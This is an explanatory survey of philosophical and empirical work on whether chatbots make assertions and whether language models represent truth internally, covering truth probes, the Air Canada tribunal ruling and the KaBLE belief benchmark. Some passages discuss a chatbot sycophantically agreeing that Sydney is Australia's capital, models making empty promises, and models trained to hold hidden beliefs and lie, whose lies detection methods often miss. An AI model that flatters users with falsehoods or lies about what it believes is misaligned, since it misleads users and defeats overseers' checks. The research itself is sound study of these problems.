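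The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed a fourth account, based on the common ground, which is what the participants in a conversation take for granted. To assert that Canberra is Australia's capital is to propose adding that claim to the common ground. If nobody objects, the next speaker can call the capital a quiet city without explaining which city she means. Speakers therefore have to keep track of what others take for granted. The account needs something more to distinguish assertion from supposition, because saying "Suppose the capital were Sydney" also changes what the participants take for granted, at least temporarily.

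### The case for chatbot assertion

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, giving information is arguably part of a chatbot's function, since people would not use chatbots as they do if the answers were seldom informative. Second, a chatbot can apparently do different things with words, such as ask, warn, recommend, quote and pretend. Third, people worry when a chatbot answers a factual question with a false sentence, but not when it includes one in a short story they requested. This difference makes sense if the chatbot presents only the factual answer as true.

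The last reason is that chatbots often defend their claims, explain them, avoid contradicting them in the next sentence and withdraw them when a user shows that they lack support. Williams and Bayne say this behaviour makes a much stronger initial case for chatbots than anyone could make for a clock or a recorded message, though they don't treat it as proof.

The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller argued that if an airport employee's announcement over a loudspeaker is an assertion, the same announcement should be one when a computer makes it. It has the same function, and passengers learn the same thing from it. A defender of the commitment account could reply that passengers can blame only the airport for the computer's announcement.

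### What it takes to sanction a speaker

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn 2025) develops that answer into a theory with two conditions. A system can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it. An output has a descriptive function if its job is to be true or informative. Butlin and Viebahn agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière that training on prediction alone doesn't provide this function, so a base model fails the first condition. Models tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" in sources, may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that even these fail the second.

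As Williams and Bayne report, a speaker is open to sanction only if three things are true:

1. Other people keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first requirement, because users can learn which ones are reliable. Some may meet the second, because raters' judgments of credibility shape a model during post-training. Butlin and Viebahn think that no current chatbot meets the third. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two requirements, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. They suggest that a system has interests of the required kind only if it is conscious or cares about some features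 of itself or its surroundings.

This makes it hard to say what would count as sanctioning a chatbot. Users can rate an answer poorly or move to a competitor, and developers can retrain the model or withdraw it. Losing customers hurts the company, while a low score in reinforcement learning changes the model itself, but so far this is only a more elaborate version of the thermometer's button. To call it a sanction, we would need reason to think the change goes against something the model cares about. A system that regularly gave up other goals to protect its reputation for accuracy would be a better candidate for sanctions.

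*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats the problem as one of engineering, in which designers could formally describe norms for artificial agents covering answerability, record-keeping, and the choice of sanctions and remedies. An agent built this way might log its false statement about Sydney and send a correction to every user who received it. This would serve much of the purpose that penalties serve among people by helping to keep statements reliable. It would not satisfy Butlin and Viebahn, because the agent would still lose nothing by being wrong.

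Butlin and Viebahn's third requirement might seem to exclude some people as well. A dying man who names his attacker has no reputation left to protect, yet he is surely asserting something. They can reply that he is still the kind of being others can sanction, even if nobody will have the chance. Small children are a harder case, because a reputation for accuracy hardly matters to them.

### Proto-assertion

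Williams and Bayne think philosophers face a dilemma. Those who deny that chatbots assert have to explain why chatbots seem to, and those who think chatbots do assert have to overcome the objections about understanding, mental attitudes, awareness of other minds and norms. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever expect that a less human-centred theory of assertion would include machines. Williams and Bayne doubt this because Cappelen and Dever have neither developed such a theory nor shown that it would be better than the existing ones.

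Williams and Bayne draw their own solution from child development. A parent asks a toddler what she did today, and she says "zoo!" The parent infers that she went to the zoo. The toddler may only partly understand the word and have little idea of what her parent knows. But she can learn from correction, as when an adult tells her that the animal in her picture book is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter, which means that she has only some of the features of assertion, or has them to a limited degree. They compare her to a child who can take a few hesitant steps but can't yet walk properly.

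Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with different strengths from a toddler's. Chatbots conform to the norms of assertion much better than toddlers do, and they may also have something a little like intentions. In 2023 researchers found internal states in language models that trigger a particular task, such as naming a country's capital, across a wide range of texts. Williams and Bayne concede that models were unreliable at reasoning about other people's minds, although the studies they cite tested models that are now old. They add that adults often manage conversation with rough shortcuts instead of reasoning carefully about each other's thoughts.

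This answer also rules out the thermometer, which has too few of the relevant features to be a proto-asserter. It cannot defend or explain its readings, or switch from reporting to joking. Williams and Bayne expect that if engineers added those features one by one, we would become less sure that it wasn't asserting.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that speech acts don't come in degrees. Somebody has either made a bet or not, and they think the same is true of promising and asserting. Williams and Bayne reply that a child would then have to gain the whole capacity for assertion in a single moment, which they find implausible. They are probably right about the capacity. But people who have relied on a false statement usually want to know whether anybody is answerable for it, and it doesn't help them much to hear that the speaker partly asserted it. Nobody holds a toddler responsible for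 saying "zoo!" when she went to a farm. If chatbots resemble her in this respect, calling them proto-asserters describes them well but doesn't settle who is responsible for what they produce.

### The argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a moral reason to deny that chatbots assert. He uses "assertion" in a narrow sense, for speech that passes on knowledge in the way people do when they give their word. His argument runs roughly as follows:

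1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", which is a disposition to give proper weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. Asserting requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
4. Therefore present-day language models cannot assert.

Almotahari bases the second premise on reciprocity. Suppose a woman at a railway station asks a lost stranger whether he needs help. When he begins to explain, she says she was only curious and walks away. She has broken something like an agreement. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it no explanation or apology. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no respect for the user, since otherwise the user would owe it respect in return. Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots, and he compares them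 to gamers who dislike hurting a virtual dog even though they know it isn't real.

The tab example has another explanation. We may owe the chatbot nothing because we can't harm it, whether or not it is disposed to get things right for us. Almotahari himself suggests that we owe discursive respect only to creatures that disrespect can hurt, for example by making them feel small. He infers that the chatbot doesn't respect us either, because he holds that anything that plays the role of discursive respect in a shared inquiry must create a duty to return it. His opponents can deny that it must create this duty. A speaker's disposition to give relevant and true answers helps a hearer learn, and it is not obvious why it would help less if the hearer couldn't wrong the speaker.

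Almotahari replies to Freiman and Miller that the employee's announcement and the computer's convey knowledge in different ways. If we discovered that a human speaker did not care whether we got the right answer, we would lose our usual reason to believe her. We might still learn from her if we had separate evidence that she was reliable, but then we would be treating her like a clock. On this view, people can learn from chatbots the way they learn from instruments or animals' alarm calls. He treats young children's statements as assertions only in the everyday sense, because adults manage the conversation and don't expect the child to contribute equally. His disagreement with Williams and Bayne about toddlers is therefore partly about what "assertion" means.

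Almotahari also draws a conclusion about truth from an idea of the British philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone who could sort chess positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, would not understand what winning is. Similarly, to understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, one must know how truth guides people when they make assertions. Almotahari argues that this knowledge requires respect for one's hearers, so it is doubtful that language models understand what truth is.

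Confidence tricksters are a problem for this step because they know how truth guides assertion and use that knowledge against people they don't respect. Almotahari can answer that tricksters are capable of respect but don't exercise it, just as a violinist with an injured hand may still know how to play a sonata. He thinks a model, by contrast, lacks a way of being vulnerable and would need to acquire one. But he would still need to explain why someone who couldn't be hurt by disrespect couldn't know how truth guides assertion. He presents the argument as a doubt that defenders of language models have to answer rather than as a proof.

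### Proxies and make-believe

Perhaps the chatbot's sentence is an assertion by somebody else. In 2013 the philosopher Philip Nickel compared machine speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. Although she speaks to the shopkeeper, her father is responsible for the request. The comparison fits best where an organisation endorses a machine's output in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department whose system issues traffic fines.

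Williams and Bayne object that ordinary conversations with a chatbot have no such principal. Nobody at the company wrote or approved the sentence about Sydney, and the user who asked the question didn't assert it. They also report Butlin and Viebahn's distinction between two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out a script only conveys another person's assertion, while a spokesperson who chooses her own words makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, so she has to meet all the usual conditions. A chatbot composes its own sentences, as a spokesperson does, so the proxy account faces the same objections as the claim that the chatbot itself makes assertions. The account still applies to a user who pastes an answer into a report under her own name, because she has adopted the words.

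Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that users are playing a game of make-believe. He accepts the arguments that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but thinks that they have meaning within the game, where the chatbot is a character who talks. The chatbot is a prop, like a doll that children imagine is a baby. People can also learn about the props or the real world through such a game. Someone who says that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine Italy as a boot, and we learn where Crotone is. In the same way, a user can imagine that Siri has told her that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, and come to know that it is.

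Mallory is more charitable to users than Weizenbaum was. Weizenbaum was startled when his secretary, who had watched him write ELIZA, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he wrote of "delusional thinking". Mallory thinks the secretary could have imagined a sympathetic listener without believing there was one.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) rejects the premise that the outputs are meaningless, for much the same reasons as the externalists. But the make-believe account doesn't depend on that premise, since users could imagine a speaker behind a meaningful sentence as easily as behind a meaningless one. Williams and Bayne raise a stronger objection. Mallory holds that a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop, and this leaves out what happens inside the machine. A child playing with a doll makes up the doll's replies, but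 when a user asks a chatbot why Canberra is the capital, the network produces the answer.

### Kinds of assertion and choices of framework

All these accounts may describe something real. In the talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertoric force to different degrees. This would explain why many people feel both that language models assert things and that they don't.

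Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks that much of the dispute arises because philosophers treat the requirements of a favourite theory, such as Grice's intentions, as conditions for using language at all. In his example, a model outputs "The capital of France is Paris", and users can infer that Paris is in France, rule out Lyon as the capital and challenge the claim if they disagree. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A speaker is responsive if she adjusts and repairs what she says when others challenge it, and she owns the norms if she treats her claims as commitments for which others can hold her to account. He concludes that language models are responsive but do not own the norms, and he recommends asking which of the two matters for a given purpose. A tourist who wants directions to parliament needs only responsiveness, but a customer who wants compensation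 needs someone who owns the claim.

The table applies the accounts to a chatbot's answer to a straightforward question about Australia's capital.

| Account | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a belief | An assertion, if the model is capable of belief | A lie or an honest error, depending on what the model believes |
| Norm of knowledge or belief | An assertion, if the norm applies to the model | A breach of the knowledge norm, and of the belief norm if the model doesn't believe it |
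| Commitment | An assertion, if the model can owe an answer | A claim that the model must defend or withdraw |
| Common ground | An assertion, if the model tracks what the user takes for granted | A proposal that the user should reject |
| Butlin and Viebahn | Not an assertion, though it may have a descriptive function | A failure of that function, if the model has it |
| Williams and Bayne | A proto-assertion | A false proto-assertion |
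| Almotahari | Not an assertion, but useful if the model is reliable | A misleading signal |
| Proxy | An assertion by the company or user, if either endorses it | A false assertion by whoever endorsed it |
| Make-believe (Mallory) | An assertion by an imagined speaker | A false assertion by an imagined speaker, and a misleading prop |
| Pluralism (Marsili) | An assertion in some senses more than in others | A false assertion in those same senses |
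| Leighton | A contribution that responds to norms | A contribution that users can correct but the model doesn't own |

### Lie, error or neither

Whether "Sydney" is a lie also depends on how the model came to produce it. If a base model writes "Sydney" while continuing a web page that has already wrongly named it as Australia's capital, the model has predicted the text well, so it has neither lied nor failed in its function. A chatbot that writes a story in which the government has moved to Sydney hasn't lied or erred either.

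A model tuned for correctness might answer "Sydney" however users word a question about Australia's capital, perhaps because its training text was wrong. That answer is an error because the model has failed in its function, whether or not it has asserted anything. The answer is not a lie, because nothing suggests that the model takes another city to be the capital.

A chatbot is most plausibly lying when it agrees with a user who insists that Sydney is Australia's capital, though it names Canberra when asked neutrally. To have lied, it must still have believed the capital was Canberra, and its reply must have been an assertion. Many definitions of lying also require that it meant to deceive the user. Those who call chatbots bullshitters would say that it was merely indifferent to the truth.

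*The Polite Liar* (2025) assumes that models assert. Its example is a model that gives the time of a meeting without access to a calendar, thereby claiming knowledge it doesn't have. This breaks the knowledge norm if the norm applies to the model. Despite the paper's title, though, it isn't enough to make the statement a lie, since someone who makes up a time may have no belief about when the meeting is.

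### Who answers for a false statement

A tribunal can hold a company liable for a chatbot's false statement without deciding whether the statement is an assertion. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable because a chatbot on its website had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the rest of the site.

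A general-purpose chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, and its developer makes no claim about most of them. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this leaves a gap in responsibility, because speakers owe the truth to the particular people they address. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that gives a user the Hong Kong start time for a film when he is back in Amsterdam. The user feels that Alexa owed him the right time. Amazon may owe him a refund, but nobody at the company told him anything about the film.

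The assistant in Löhr's example promises to be more careful in future, but such promises can be empty. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that four small models made empty promises in 45.9 per cent of their responses when they had no tool for keeping a promise, compared with 4.4 per cent for a frontier model.

Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we should broaden our concept of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second. Fenoglio holds that accountability cannot pass to machines. If Löhr is right, he still has to say what users could demand from a responsible chatbot beyond the correction and apology they can already get.

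The gap also affects people who repeat what a chatbot has told them. If a teacher learned from a colleague that Sydney was Australia's capital, she can refer her pupils to the colleague, who then has to defend the claim or withdraw it and may suffer a loss of reputation. If she copied the claim from a chatbot, she can put the pupils' question to the chatbot, but on Butlin and Viebahn's view it has no reputation that it could care about losing. The teacher does have one, and she made the assertion herself when she repeated the sentence to her class as fact.

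## Whether models represent truth internally

A chatbot that agrees with a user that Sydney is Australia's capital has lied only if it believes the capital is Canberra. Asking it what it believes may not help, because its second answer may be no more honest than the first. Researchers have therefore searched language models for internal activity that differs between true and false statements, regardless of what the models output.

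### A probe in two dimensions

Researchers often probe the vector for a statement's last word or full stop, where attention can gather information from the whole statement. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how a probe works. The invented figures below represent a model's internal states for four statements.

| Statement | Label | Internal state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
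| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | True | (4, 1) | 11 |
| Paris is in France. | True | (6, 3) | 15 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | False | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | False | (3, 4) | 5 |

The average state is (5, 2) for the true statements and (2, 3) for the false ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, −1), the candidate truth direction. To score a statement, the probe multiplies the first number in its state by 3 and subtracts the second. The true statements average 13 and the false ones 3, so the probe puts the cut-off halfway, at 8. If "Wellington is the capital of New Zealand" has the state (5, 4), its score is 11 and the probe classifies it as true.

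If a probe does this reliably with new statements, the model's states contain information that separates the two groups. To test whether the probe itself creates the pattern, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals, using a Llama-3.1-8B network with random weights. They measured how often a true statement scores higher than a false one (the AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random network and 1.0 on the trained one, so the pattern came from the model's training.

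A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to edit the model's internal state and see whether the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT. The probe may also be detecting something other than truth. In the toy example, "Paris" occurs with "France" more often than with "Japan", and the probe could be picking up on that.

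### A search without labels

A probe that learns from labels can repeat the labellers' mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on logic. They took yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻). One of the two must be true and the other false. Their classifier turns each internal state into a probability *p* that the answer is true, and training adjusts it to minimise

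L = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + (min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)})²,

averaged over all the questions.

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A classifier could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the smaller probability unless it is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04. A classifier could make the confidence loss zero by giving every answer a probability of zero, but the consistency loss would then be 1.

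The words "Yes" and "No" themselves also affect the internal states. The researchers reduced this effect by subtracting the average state of all the "Yes" versions from the state of each one, and did the same for the "No" versions.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7 per cent of the time. The researchers also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA's internal states did not fall, which suggests that a model's states can contain a right answer when its output is wrong.

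However, the loss does not depend on whether the answers are true. A classifier that followed what most websites say would also give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and could have a loss of zero. The loss also does not determine which of the two groups is the true one, and in their tests the researchers counted whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, and the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

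### Changing a model's verdict

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) went back to using labelled statements, but chose very simple ones. These were about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They added opposites, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

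In two-dimensional plots of the two larger models' internal states, true and false statements about the same topic formed visibly separate groups. But the direction from false to true was not always the same. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for "larger than" comparisons of numbers was opposite to the one for "smaller than", and at one layer the direction for statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the one for their negations. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons shared a direction.

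Marks and Tegmark suggest that a network may represent both truth and close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both the true sentence "Beijing is in China" and the false sentence "Beijing is not in China". A probe trained only on sentences like the first can't separate truth from association, but one also trained on their opposites can't rely on association. Adding opposites did improve accuracy on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly, although the comparisons and translations share little vocabulary.

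The negations also help separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Across the negated translations, the truth of a statement and the probability the model gave it had a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, so the truth probes were not just detecting how likely the text was.

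To test whether the models used the directions, the researchers had the models label Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE. They added the truth direction to the internal states for false statements and subtracted it from those for true ones. In the table, 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled a false statement TRUE as confidently as it normally labels a true one, or the reverse. Logistic regression, a standard method, looks for the best dividing line. The other rows use the difference between averages, as in the toy example.

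| Source of the direction | 13 billion: false to true | 13 billion: true to false | 70 billion: false to true | 70 billion: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

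In the smaller model, logistic regression found directions that classified statements about as well but had much less effect on the verdicts. Accurate classification is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the direction. The last row is some evidence against the claim that the edits changed a representation of truth, because a direction for likely text also changed many verdicts. This may be because truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish sentences used for this test. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, with such simple statements, they cannot distinguish truth from what is commonly believed or easy to verify.

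### Negation and rival explanations

An earlier probe had failed on negations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe how they tested a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose datasets included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negations, even if it had been trained on other negated sentences. The probe could not have been detecting truth, since "not" reverses the truth of a sentence.

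Researchers can easily add negations to the data, but other explanations of a probe's accuracy are harder to rule out. Researchers need examples whose truth nobody seriously disputes, and such examples are usually also easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe could be just as accurate by detecting any of these properties instead of truth. One test would use statements on which a popular belief conflicts with reference works. If web pages named Sydney as Australia's capital more often than Canberra, a probe that still classified "Canberra" as true would not be following the most common claim, but it might still be detecting agreement with encyclopedias.

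Another problem is that the labels used to train a probe may differ from the model's own classification. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no information either way. A probe trained to call the statement false would be learning the researchers' classification.

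A probe for a model's beliefs should reproduce the model's mistakes. If a model had learned only from atlases that named the wrong capital for a country, a probe that still gave the right one would not be measuring the model's beliefs.

### Four standards for belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs in a model's internal states and propose four standards for calling a state belief-like. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

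Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement is that what researchers decode from a model's internal state must be mostly true on subjects the model should know about. Someone trying to understand an unfamiliar language similarly starts by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, but doesn't assume that they are right about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein want the model's true beliefs to help explain why it performs well.

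Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. A model that accepts "Paris is in France" should reject "Paris is not in France", and should treat "Paris is in France and Proust was French" the same whichever half comes first. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. As the consistency loss shows, however, many things that aren't beliefs can also be coherent.

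Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work for cities, numbers and every other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is pragmatic. A network might track truth differently for each subject, and a functionalist could still credit it with beliefs if the states that tracked truth played the right causal role. But researchers could not then read its beliefs on a new subject for which they had no labels to train another probe.

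The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. In one of their examples, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers edit its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. Marks and Tegmark's edits are a more limited test, because they changed how a model labelled a statement but not what it did with the information. Use is also difficult to test in general, because an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same belief to produce opposite answers.

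### Do truth directions generalise?

To test coherence across a range of models, Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B. They succeeded on five with Llama-3.1-70B and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. The researchers conclude that the earlier failures under negation were due more to the models than to the probes, since the type of probe made little difference with stronger models. However, "success" here means only an AUROC above 0.5, which is better than chance but far from reliable detection.

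Probes trained on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though on several topics they worked less well with "or". Bao and colleagues report that such probes also worked on question answering, including questions whose answers depend on a supplied text. Success across these tasks is better evidence that the model represents truth uniformly than accuracy on one kind of sentence would be.

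A model trained to predict text could learn to separate truth from falsehood because the distinction helps with prediction. If a web page contains several factual mistakes, for example, a model that detects them can assign a higher probability to further mistakes. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false. The network first memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones, and its predictions improved. This explains how a truth direction could arise without anyone rewarding truth. But a network that learns only from text can identify mistakes only by comparing them with what other text supports, so the direction may represent what is generally said rather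 than what is true.

Detecting lies is a harder test, because the model's output has to differ from its belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which their written reasoning confirmed. He compared two kinds of probe with a classifier based on output probabilities and a judge that read the reasoning. In tests on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, which were simply instructed to lie, all four methods worked better on more capable models. On the specially trained models, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. The judge averaged 82 per cent accuracy over lies and honest answers, but partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the written reasoning. He concludes that present lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

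### Neither true nor false

The probe in the toy example has to classify everything as true or false. Its score for "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" falls on one side of 8 or the other, although neither place exists. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made up thousands of such statements to represent things a model could not have learned. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights. Ordinary probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even with an added procedure that allowed a "neither" result.

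The researchers' own method trains three probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest. It also examines every token instead of only the last, because "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until "Latvia" is added. This method classified the statements more accurately and carried over better to new subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exactly opposite, as they would be if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line. A measure of how many independent directions the two probes use came to 1.93, where a single line would give 1.

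A model can therefore have a state for "not supported" that differs from its state for "false". However, the "not supported" state may instead represent unfamiliarity, because invented names are both unfamiliar and unsupported. A probe that detected only unfamiliar names would also pick out Staakess. Testing claims about real but obscure towns would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Do fiction and falsehood separate?

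Unsupported statements differ from fiction. A model may have processed a great deal of text about Sherlock Holmes, none of which supports the claim that he existed. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added sentences from fiction to the earlier datasets, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from *SpongeBob SquarePants*. They counted these sentences as neither true nor false, even when they were correct within the story, because they wanted to measure truth in the real world.

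The researchers first trained a probe on 21 models' states to separate true statements from everything else. They then retrained it with the fictional statements moved into the "true" group, and counted how many real truths the new probe no longer recognised:

retraction rate = true statements no longer classified as true / true statements originally classified as true.

Whether the researchers moved fictional or newly invented statements, the typical rate stayed below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medicines and 8 per cent for definitions. The true statements evidently occupy a region that stays largely intact when the probe's boundary changes. However, this test changed only the probe's labels, not the model. When the researchers instead put 100 statements about invented cities into the prompt, the typical model no longer accepted about half of the true statements about cities that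 it had accepted before, compared with about a quarter when the statements in the prompt came from fiction.

These results measure how stable true statements are, not how well fiction separates from falsehood. Even a good separation in these sentences would be hard to interpret, because a probe could be detecting the name Bikini Bottom rather than the fact that the place is fictional.

A better test would vary the kind of text and its truth independently, as in the earlier table with an encyclopedia and a Sherlock Holmes novel. Researchers could place a true sentence about London in both a guidebook and a novel, then do the same with a false one. A probe for the kind of text should separate the guidebook from the novel for either sentence, and a probe for truth should separate the true sentence from the false one in both settings. The test would also need sentences that are true only in the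 story, such as the one about Holmes's address, to find out whether a model distinguishes them from simple mistakes.

### A sentence no probe can classify

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe could capture truth completely, however good the model or the training data. His argument adapts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a complete account of which of its own sentences are true. Take any fixed probe that classifies sentences as TRUE or FALSE, and give it this sentence:

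"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

1. If the probe classifies the sentence as TRUE, the sentence has described the result wrongly. It is therefore false, and the probe has made a mistake.
2. If the probe classifies it as FALSE, the sentence has described the result correctly. It is therefore true, and the probe has again made a mistake.

Engineers can't solve the problem by correcting this one result, because changing the result also changes whether the sentence is true. The argument applies to any probe that the language can describe, whether or not it uses straight lines or averages, and English can describe every probe.

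One way to avoid the liar paradox is to allow degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If "This sentence is not true" has the value *x*, it should also have the value 1 − *x*, so *x* = 1/2 is a consistent answer. But Jansma points out that a new paradox appears with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1, and if its score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should score 0, so no score is consistent. Restricting the language to operations that change smoothly with the score would exclude this sentence, but also ordinary exact statements about scores.

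Jansma tried the argument on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. He trained a probe on 120 sentences, and it classified 94 per cent of 36 new ones correctly. Its scores for paradoxical sentences about itself were scattered, though it classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly. Jansma describes the experiment as only an illustration, because the logical argument would hold whatever scores the probe gave.

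The argument rules out a probe that classifies every English sentence correctly, but it doesn't limit accuracy on statements about capitals or medicines, because these don't mention the probe. People face the same problem. Someone asked "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" can't answer correctly with either "yes" or "no", but she may still know every capital in the world. A probe that could decline to answer would avoid the mistake but would leave some sentences unclassified.

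Jansma's title is therefore stronger than his conclusion. His reasoning applies to classifiers of any design, so it gives no particular reason to doubt that true and false statements of ordinary fact separate along a direction. He accepts that such probes work surprisingly well in simple cases. His argument rules out a guarantee covering everything a model might output, but everyday factual probes have more ordinary weaknesses. Among the 36 new sentences, Jansma's probe misclassified only arithmetic ones, such as "five times seven is thirty-five".

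## Whether models' answers keep truth, belief and fiction apart

A probe can find a pattern that a model never uses, so a model's answers remain important evidence of whether it grasps truth. Someone who grasps truth can tell it apart from things that often accompany it. She understands that a person can believe something false, that a false sentence in a novel need not be a mistake, and that asserting a sentence means vouching for it. Researchers have written test questions for each of these distinctions.

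### False beliefs in the first and third person

Suppose a user types "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is yes, because the question is about the user's belief, not about Australia. This question follows the format of KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions. In a study published in 2025, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues put them to 24 language models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* describe KaBLE's 13 types of question. Some ask the model to verify a claim, which may follow a phrase such as "I know that". Others ask what the user or a third person believes, or involve one person's knowledge of what another knows, as in "James knows that Mary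 knows".

Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives separate averages for models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and for GPT-4o and its successors.

| Measure | Older models | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true claims | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false claims | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when the belief is false, "I believe that …" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
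| Drop when the belief is false, "Mary believes that …" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

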